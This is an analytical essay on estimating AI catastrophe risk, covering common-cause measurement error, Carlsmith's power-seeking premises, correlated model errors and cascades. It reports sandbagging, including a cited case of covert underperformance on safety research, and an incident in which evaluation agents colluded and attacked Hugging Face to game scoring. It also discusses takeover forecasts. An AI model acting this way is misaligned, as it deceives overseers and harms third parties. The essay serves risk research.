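All nine cyber models rely on test scores to show what AI can do. If the tests miss some of an AI system's abilities, the estimates in every scenario could be too low at once, a possibility Murray and colleagues describe as a "massive common cause of underestimation". Tests can miss abilities because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw them out, or because the system deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

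Suppose the nine models each give an expected loss of $100 million, based on the measured scores. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the tests missed important abilities, in which case each scenario's true expected loss is $500 million. The overall expected loss is then $1.62 billion, 80% above the reported $900 million.

Modelling more scenarios wouldn't reduce this error. If each scenario had an independent 20% chance of being wrong in this way, the chance that all nine were wrong would be about one in two million, but because they rely on the same tests, it is one in five. Mortgage ratings had a similar problem. A single assumption about house prices affected the ratings of thousands of securities, and rating more of them didn't test that assumption.

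There is now evidence of deliberate underperformance. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

Test scores can also overstate an AI system's abilities. Murray and colleagues note that a system may do well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on the benchmark's own data. In that case, all the scenarios that use the benchmark could overstate the harm. A shared measurement error could therefore make the estimates too high or too low, but it would not average out across scenarios.

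Murray and colleagues have not yet added the probability of under-measurement to their models, but they expect it would matter more than any other input. Even assuming the test scores are right, the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware already span a factor of about 200.

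## Do long chains of probabilities make estimates of AI catastrophe too low?

Researchers have no baseline for how often humans lose control of AI, so they have usually split the argument for worrying about it into premises, given each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities. Critics object that multiplying enough of them gives a low estimate almost regardless of the evidence.

These estimates are modeled on a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A later analyst searched two online forums for similar models with probabilities attached and found eleven, one by Carlsmith himself and ten by reviewers of his report.

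### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and thereby destroy most of humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they would gain from controlling people. More power helps with almost any goal, so a misaligned system, whose goals differ from what its developers intended, might try to seize it.

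| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
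| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. The result ranged from about 1% to 40% depending on whether the premises were given low or high probabilities, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

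A chain of probabilities is easy to update. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain can set both to 100%, keep Carlsmith's other numbers, and get an estimate of 9.9%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the main objection the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his existing beliefs about Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after seeing Trump win the earlier ones.

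This mistake, which SaferAI's experts were told to avoid, grows with the length of the chain. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening if governments cope badly with AI and a 20% chance if they cope well, and both cases are equally likely. Each step then has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying three of these chances gives 12.5%, but the correct probability that all three steps happen is 26%. With six steps, multiplying gives 1.6%, while the correct probability is 13%.

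People also hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, because it sounds overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that prediction markets in late March gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then being chosen at the convention. A cautious forecaster might have lowered both, which would have made the overall estimate lower.

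Finally, a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith acknowledged this and called the product of his probabilities a lower bound. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the bias explained most of Carlsmith's result. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps pushes the answer toward 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between the two.

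Carlsmith had already tried a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent. In a more casual test of himself, Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and took the difference as a sign that he was making the mistake too.

### How much does better conditioning change?

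Suppose Carlsmith did fail to imagine the later stages vividly enough. If safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, some company will probably release a dangerous one. If misaligned AI then causes $1 trillion of damage, earlier warnings have presumably failed. Raising the probability of that damage from 65% to 85%, and the probability that it grows into a complete loss of human power from 40% to 70%, increases the total from 5.1% to 11.8%. Carlsmith told Soares he was thinking about revising the 40% estimate for this reason.

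Better conditioning on the last three premises could not raise Carlsmith's estimate to Soares's, however. Carlsmith gives the first three premises a joint probability of 21%, so that would be his total even if the last three were certain. Soares gives the first three 77%, about 3.7 times as much, and his joint probability for the last three is higher than Carlsmith's by about the same factor.

Much of the early gap comes from the premise that safe systems are hard to build, which Soares puts at 90% and Carlsmith at 40%. Carlsmith doubted that this difficulty depends much on how soon powerful AI arrives, so imagining an early arrival wouldn't necessarily raise his 40%. The two disagree about AI as well as about how to estimate probabilities.

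Carlsmith also defended long chains in principle. The claim that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you requires several unlikely events, so an analyst should multiply their probabilities. In his view, the skill lies in dividing an argument at its real uncertainties. If one cause drives several premises, such as very rapid AI progress or general incompetence in society's response, the analyst should make that cause a separate premise.

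He was less worried about routes to catastrophe that his estimate left out, and doubted that they accounted for anywhere near half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, including them would less than double his estimate.

### Can the choice of premises make an estimate too high?

Soares suggested turning the argument around and listing what humanity needs to survive. His example listed at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives only a 22.5% chance of survival.

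Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if one or more of the three were missing. If the chance of surviving in that case were 30%, the overall chance of survival would be 46%, about twice the estimate that requires all three. Treating a helpful condition as necessary lowers the estimated chance of the outcome, so a chain of requirements for survival can exaggerate the risk.

A shared world view can also make the estimate too high. Someone who gives all six of Carlsmith's premises 95% gets a 74% chance of catastrophe. Suppose all six numbers assume one theory of how AI will develop, the theory has a 50% chance of being wrong, and each premise would be only 50% likely if it is wrong. The chance of catastrophe is then 38%. An optimist's estimates can also depend on a single theory without making that clear. Carlsmith noted that most of the people he discussed these issues with were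 already worried about them, and that he found it hard to correct for this.

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* criticises Carlsmith's chain for leaving out common causes and replaces it with a network in which one factor can affect several others. The network's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI is 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100.

In the essay's introductory example, the estimate falls because the inputs change. The example starts with a 30% chance that advanced AI is feasible and an 80% chance that people build it if it is, which gives 24%. Adding a factor for incentives lowers the answer to 17%, but the new inputs imply only a 56% chance that people build feasible AI, down from 80%. Unpacking a premise can show that the original estimate was too high, but it doesn't lower an estimate that was right.

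### Does using distributions "dissolve" the risk?

People are unsure of each premise, so a single number for each may seem misleading. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist who writes as Froolow replaced the numbers with distributions. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's premises, assumed that people build human-level AI, and excluded cases where somebody deliberately orders it to cause a catastrophe.

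Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk. Froolow then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had developed to study why we see no alien civilisations. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and at least 50% in about 5% of them. Froolow's headline figure was the geometric mean of the results, 1.6%.

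The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. Drawing the factors independently leaves the simple average unchanged, apart from sampling error. Froolow puts the simple average at perhaps around 15%.

For a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, the relevant average is the ordinary one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 50% chance that it is 40%. The geometric mean is 2%, but the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Participants in a forum discussion of the essay also disputed its use of the geometric mean. The geometric mean is better suited to combining the opinions of different forecasters, but most of Froolow's 5,000 simulated forecasters hold a mixture of views that no respondent gave.

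Unlike SaferAI's sampling, that mixing also removes any tendency for people who give one high answer to give others. Froolow calls the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated parameters, and says his result holds only under quite specific assumptions about the structure of the risk. One assumption is that people build only one such AI. If they built ten, and each had an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 15%.

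The distribution is still useful because it suggests that finding out whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world would be worth much more than refining the average. Froolow recommends research on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI.

His survey also provides a rough test of the multiple-stage fallacy, because he also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the steps gave 18.7%. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying the steps lowered the estimate by about a fifth to a quarter, a much smaller gap than the one between Carlsmith and Soares. The true effect could be larger, because respondents may have tried to make their answers agree. The test also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

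### A model that readers can adjust

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built with the modelling software Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose median estimate of catastrophe is 9.15%. The modellers also fitted a distribution to the reviewers' disagreement. Under that distribution, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%.

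Users can also give weight to arguments outside the chain, such as comparisons with earlier technological revolutions. The modellers warn against counting the arguments on each side, because many share the same assumptions, just as separate failures can share a common cause.

The software makes it easy to see which premise two people disagree about, but it can't show whether either is right. The spread of expert opinion measures only how much the experts disagree. A few reviewers were reluctant to use Carlsmith's premises at all, so the spread may also leave out the views of people who would have divided the problem differently.

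### Should governments use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and the record of small impacts. In their view, forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a comparable record nor a reliable theory, so the forecasts are guesses.

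Those guesses vary enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. An AI expert at the 75th percentile gave 12%, at least 100 times as much as a forecaster at the 25th.

Track records don't help much in judging forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never reports a figure below 1%. They calculate that, with a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it and to take up forecasting.

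They object to governments using such forecasts to restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, because they think a government owes the people it restricts a better justification than a guess. They don't object to private companies or academics using the forecasts.

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Governments can use the forecasts alongside scenario planning. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say restrictions are unnecessary either.

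Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not treat an estimate of 5% as a measurement. But the government has to choose some policy, and allowing open releases also depends on a judgement about the risk. A chain of probabilities at least gives the public separate claims to challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about scoring forecasts is strongest for disputes between 1% and one in a million, and the current dispute is partly about much higher probabilities over shorter periods.

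### The direct judgements of late 2026

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would make the decisions that matter on Earth and humans couldn't stop them (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk at about 10% for the next year (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so he seems to expect the danger to grow.

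The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

Both men gave these figures as overall judgements, whereas Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of a list of premises. Christiano does reason partly in steps, though. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If every takeover in that year required such a system, his 10% would imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover once one existed.

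Direct judgements avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, but they make it harder to see why two people disagree. They also don't show that Carlsmith's original 5% was too low, because takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe are different outcomes, and Christiano and Hubinger had five more years of evidence. Christiano's claim about powerful AI can at least be checked by late 2027, if companies don't slow down.

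### What a chain can represent about a cascade

Carlsmith's chain includes a cascade, from misaligned systems causing $1 trillion of damage to humanity losing power altogether. In DICE, the economy recovers from almost anything, but Carlsmith gives a 40% probability that recovery fails. If the probability for each step were right, the product would also be right, however complicated the events behind it were.

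Those numbers are hard to find because the 40% has to summarise everything that happens after the damage begins. Carlsmith expects accidents to lead to corrections, such as product recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from its failures, or cautious companies might lose out to competitors. He also describes how a misaligned system could behave well for years and then seek power once other systems had weakened society enough. He says such situations are hard to analyse in any detail because they involve so many actors and feedback loops.

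A chain of yes-or-no premises can't represent those loops, and it is especially bad at representing gradual harms. For example, AI-assisted fraud could reduce trust in institutions, which could make them slower to regulate AI and allow more fraud. The harm could grow for decades without any AI system seeking power. Carlsmith deliberately left such harms outside the scope of his estimate, so anyone who treats his figure as the total risk from AI will miss them.

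Even within its scope, the chain can't distinguish between a society that recovers fully from all but the largest failures and one that gets a little weaker with each failure. Both could have a 40% chance of losing control after the first trillion dollars of damage. A government should concentrate on preventing the largest failures in the first society, but in the second, repairing the damage from small ones may matter just as much. To see this, an analyst would need a model that tracks the condition of society's defences over time.

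## Is there evidence that AI failures are correlated or spread?

There is good evidence that AI systems tend to fail together, but less that one system's failure spreads to others. None of the evidence for spread comes from a cascade through a whole society.

The evidence comes from incidents, experiments and theoretical models. An incident proves that something can happen, but not how often. An experiment can measure how often, though usually in artificial conditions. A theoretical model shows only what would follow if its assumptions were true.

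Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish between the failure of a single model that many people rely on and the failure of several models in the same way at the same time. A company can protect itself from the first by using another model, but that doesn't help if both models fail together.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills, intending each to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

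Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

The 700 attackers were no more than about 3.5% of the agents OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. If each had joined independently with a probability of 3.5%, we would expect about 19 of them to attack, not 480 or more.

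That comparison exaggerates the effect of contact, because most of the agents that found each other had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. Still, an analyst who treated each copy as an independent trial would have badly misjudged how many might attack at once.

This seems to have been both a common-cause failure and a cascade. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Similar agents facing similar obstacles had come up with the same idea independently, as we would expect from a common cause.

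But the attack also spread among the agents on the board. After one found a way in and another shared the discovery, the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. To find out how much of the rise came from contact, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks without letting them communicate.

METR's investigation shared a possible cause of failure with the attack it examined, because both involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the model had joined the attack, and the investigators relied on it to do much of the reading because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days on site. They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

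Other companies had similar problems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. The models may share a tendency to do this, or the companies may have made similar mistakes in setting up their tests. We can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many evaluations went as planned.

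### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Experiments with exam questions provide better numbers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and that 349 models gave to another 12,000. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

In the first set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In the second set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying from a second leading supplier may therefore provide less protection against errors than it seems to.

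Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and each question has three wrong answers. If their errors are independent and random, they will give the same wrong answer to about 0.33% of questions. If the second model also misses half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the figure is 3%, nine times as high. Correlated errors matter to a company that uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

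A test on Colombian law shows how little a vote among models can help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

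A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), also found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident errors, but it used only 46 questions and one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges this way of measuring similarity. Two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are hard, and each model answers every easy question and 80% of the hard ones correctly. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all questions, so an analyst who multiplied these error rates would expect both to be wrong on 1%. Both are wrong on 2%, even though one model's errors on the hard questions don't help predict the other's.

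Jo and colleagues reanalysed both sets of exam answers that Kim and colleagues had used, and adjusted for how hard each question was and how appealing each wrong answer was. Most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

They then found a problem with their correction. They had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would make a question look hard. When they used only OpenAI's models, those models did not seem unusually similar. As they added models from other companies, the similarity reappeared. They concluded that they could not tell whether the models are really alike or the questions explain the agreement.

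Under either explanation, a risk model has to account for models failing together, because a hard question is itself a common cause of failure. A hospital that relies on two models to catch a dangerous prescription needs to know how often both miss it, whatever the reason. The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy. If the models learned the same misconception in training, a differently trained model might help, but if the case is hard for everyone, a third opinion may be no better than the first two.

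Researchers also disagree about how harmful such similarity is. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a 2021 theory by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements. Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that using one algorithm for all decisions in a field such as hiring or lending is less of a problem than critics suppose.

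These studies mostly measure mistakes rather than misconduct. Two models that choose the same wrong answer about contract law won't necessarily both try to cheat on a test. The incidents of summer 2026 are more relevant to whether models misbehave in the same ways, but they came from a few companies and were not experiments.

### When a new model suddenly succeeds

Failures can also be related because many attackers gain the same ability at once. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, although the institute had not planted a way in for them to find.

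Several conditions made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

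The true success rate probably did not jump all the way from 0% to 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about 5% of the time. Thesis9 also reports that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. On a different set of cyber tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate rose substantially but less sharply, from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

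Gradual progress can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps. If a model has to complete every step and has the same chance of success at each, its chance of finishing the task is that chance raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success rate at each step | Finishes a 9-step attack | Finishes a 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 39% | 3% |
| 96% | 69% | 27% |
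| 99% | 91% | 72% |

An earlier test falls in the middle of this range. The AI Security Institute built a simulated attack with 32 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of them on average but finished the whole attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. Scoring each step would have made the model look fairly capable, even though it usually failed to complete the attack.

This is a problem for anyone who draws a smooth curve directly from a benchmark score to annual harm. When success rates are already high, raising each step's rate by three percentage points can nearly triple the number of successful attacks. SaferAI's cyber models are less prone to this mistake because they estimate each step separately and multiply the results. Their experts could draw a smooth curve for each step and still get a steep rise in the product, but they would need test tasks that can distinguish a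 96% success rate from a 99% one.

The two Astra models also show why it is risky to treat the factors in such a risk model as unrelated. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. A new model can therefore raise both the number of attempts an attacker can afford and the chance that each one works.

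Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of change. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete reliably was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

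Harm has not followed capability so closely. In late September 2026, companies were fixing their software at a record rate, but there was still no visible matching rise in cyberattacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The AI that criminals can easily obtain may therefore be a better guide to future harm than what the best model can do.

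### Could AI traders all sell at once?

Trading firms that use similar models could all sell at once in response to the same news. Jon Danielsson, who helped develop the idea of endogenous risk, has argued with the economist Andreas Uthemann that AI's speed could make financial crises more intense. They also think AI could calm markets, depending on its goals and the severity of the shock. Their argument is based on how markets work, not on events they observed.

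Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, turn a similar concern into a mathematical model. Extreme losses grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − r), where r = φρβ/λ.

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly AI predictions affect what they predict, and λ is how far a trade moves the price. The first formula is the formula for the average size of a cascade, with r in place of the number of further failures each failure causes.

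The formula also separates correlation from spreading. If β is zero, r is zero and losses are not amplified. Similar signals still make prices more volatile, because many firms make the same mistake, but the mistake doesn't reinforce itself. In the model, a cascade requires both similar signals and feedback, such as firms retraining their AI on prices moved by its earlier predictions.

Meng and Chen used the holdings of nearly 11,000 investment managers from 2013 to 2024 to estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. In periods of market stress, the returns of the institutions they classed as AI users differed from each other about as much as in calm periods, while the differences among other institutions grew by 41%. We would expect this if AI users make the same mistakes in both calm and stressed markets.

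Meng and Chen's study is still weak evidence for the size of the effect. They acknowledge that their data are quarterly and cover few crises. Their estimate that 70% of institutions use AI is based partly on how similar managers' holdings have become, but that can happen for other reasons, such as the popularity of the same few shares. They also describe λ as market depth in one place and as its inverse in another. In their equations, more AI makes each trade move prices less, which usually means a deeper market, so it is hard to see how the equations support their claim that AI makes markets shallower.

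Real market crashes don't establish whether AI causes failures to spread. Meng and Chen mention the one-day fall of 12.4% in Japan's Nikkei share index in August 2024, after a modest change in interest rates. The fall illustrates how a small shock can become a large one, but they don't show that AI caused it. Investors can also sell together without AI, as those using portfolio insurance did in 1987 by following a simple formula. To show that AI caused a crash, a researcher would have to know which orders came from AI systems and what the firms using those systems would have done without them.

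### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and one of Hacker's co-authors, calls this a decisive catastrophe. She contrasts it with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms such as fraud, manipulation and cyberattacks gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

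An accumulative catastrophe would be hard to predict with a model that estimates each harm separately, because no single fraud or cyberattack would look catastrophic and the final shock might have nothing to do with AI.

The best reason to doubt this scenario is that societies repair themselves and learn between shocks. If every shock does the same damage, and a fixed share of the accumulated damage remains when the next one arrives, the total levels off, by the same arithmetic as for a cascade that dies out. It levels off at twice the damage of one shock if half remains each time, and at ten times if 90% remains.

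Repeated shocks cause damage that keeps growing only if they get worse or more frequent, or if they weaken society's ability to recover, as the hurricanes did to Puerto Rico's grid. People who expect adaptation to work assume that neither will happen for long.

OpenAI's response to an outage shortly before the Hugging Face attack is a small example of adaptation that failed. Heavy activity by agents caused the outage on 4 July. The company paused some evaluations, investigated, and replaced the affected system on 6 July, which erased the messages agents had been leaving each other. It resumed its experiments on 7 July. By the next evening, agents had set up new message boards, and three days later hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

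OpenAI responded quickly, but its repairs didn't prevent the agents from communicating again. The attack did not keep growing, however. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Because the incident covers one company's experience over ten days, it provides little evidence about how a country would cope over ten years.

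Measuring recovery would provide better evidence. If hospitals, banks and local governments took longer to restore their systems after each wave of AI-assisted attacks, or had less money left to prepare for the next, Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario would look much more likely. The studies of shared errors don't provide this evidence because they measure how often systems fail together, not the condition people are in afterwards.

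## What can a modeller do about cascades, and at what cost?

Nobody has good measurements of how well institutions recover from repeated AI-assisted attacks, so a modeller who wants to represent a cascade has to use weaker evidence. Some ways of representing one add a single number to an existing model, while the most ambitious replace the model with a simulation of people reacting to one another. All of them need data, and the ambitious ones usually need data that nobody has collected.

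### Adding a leak term and a common cause

In an imaginary attack on a water company, the attackers have to get into the office network, reach the computers that control the pumps, and disable the alarms. Each step works against 10% of companies. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works against 0.1% of companies.

The easiest repair is to add a leak term, a probability that covers routes the modeller hasn't listed. If attackers have a 0.5% chance of succeeding some other way, the total rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. Five sixths of the estimate then comes from a number that isn't based on a model, and the company can't use that number to decide which defence to improve.

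A modeller can get some data on leaks by freezing the list of routes and recording which routes attackers use over the following year. If a fifth of that year's successful attacks use an unlisted route, the listed routes account for only 80% of successes, and the modeller should raise the total by a quarter. This works for common crimes but not for an attack that has never happened, because there are no cases to count.

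The next repair is to give several steps a shared cause, which Murray and colleagues would represent as a "common parent" in their network. Suppose 10% of water companies neglect their security, and each step of an attack succeeds 55% of the time against them and 5% of the time against the rest. The average for each step is still 10%, so records of single steps would look the same. But the whole attack now succeeds 1.7% of the time, about 17 times the original estimate, and nearly all the successes are against the companies that neglect their security.

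Neither addition is known precisely. In the table, the leak ranges from 0.1% to 2%. In the low case for the common cause, each step works 15% of the time against half of companies and 5% against the other half. In the high case, each step works 82% of the time against a tenth of companies and 2% against the rest.

| Model of the attack | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent steps | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
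| With a leak term | 0.20% | 0.60% | 2.1% |
| With a common cause | 0.18% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| With both | 0.27% | 2.2% | 7.4% |

The central estimate rises 22-fold, and the top of the range is now 27 times the bottom. The first row looks exact only because the modeller assumed away both sources of uncertainty.

An experiment could narrow the estimate of how strongly the second step depends on the first, but it would not narrow the leak term, however many trials were run. Once the first step has worked, the second should work 10% of the time if the steps are independent, 33% in the central case and 68% in the high case. A hundred trials by professional testers who had completed the first step would easily distinguish these cases.

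Adding a common cause to the model can also count the same dependence twice. SaferAI's modellers already ask experts to judge each step assuming the earlier ones have worked. In the central case, careful experts would answer 10%, 33% and 52%, which multiply to 1.7%. If the modeller then added neglected security as a separate cause, the estimate would be too high, because the experts' answers already account for it.

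### Modelling extremes without knowing the cause

Sometimes a modeller suspects that several quantities become extreme together but can't say why. A copula with tail dependence can represent this, if the modeller can estimate how strong the dependence is.

Suppose a modeller has ten years of monthly figures for two kinds of loss. When one is in its worst 1%, the other has a 25% chance of being in its worst 1% too. That is strong dependence, yet both would be extreme together in only one month in 400 on average. There is a 74% chance that the ten-year record contains no such month.

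For AI catastrophes, there isn't even a short record. Gomes (2026) applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, and sees no way to estimate tail dependence except from analogous events such as cloud outages and faulty software updates. The estimate depends on which analogy the modeller picks. A copula is also less useful than a common parent for choosing a remedy. If the government forced the neglected water companies to improve, the modeller could recalculate the risk from the common parent, but with a copula they would have to guess the new dependence.

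Modelling the tail separately fixes a different problem, the ceiling that SaferAI's modellers put on damage. The standard method is to choose a threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible family of tail curves, to the losses above it.

Suppose 1% of successful ransomware attacks cost more than $10 million, and the losses above that level follow a simple Pareto distribution. If the exponent α is 2, those attacks cost $20 million on average and contribute $0.2 million to the average damage per attack. If α is 1.2, they cost $60 million on average and contribute $0.6 million, which is large compared with SaferAI's baseline of $0.8 million for all attacks.

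Even with 50 of these large losses on record, a modeller who estimated α at 1.2 would have a standard error of about 0.17. The average large loss would be $37 million if α were one standard error higher and $343 million if it were one standard error lower. At SaferAI's baseline rate of 128 successful attacks a year, collecting 50 such losses would take 39 years, and by then the early ones would be weak evidence about current attackers.

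### Linking scenarios and simulating reactions

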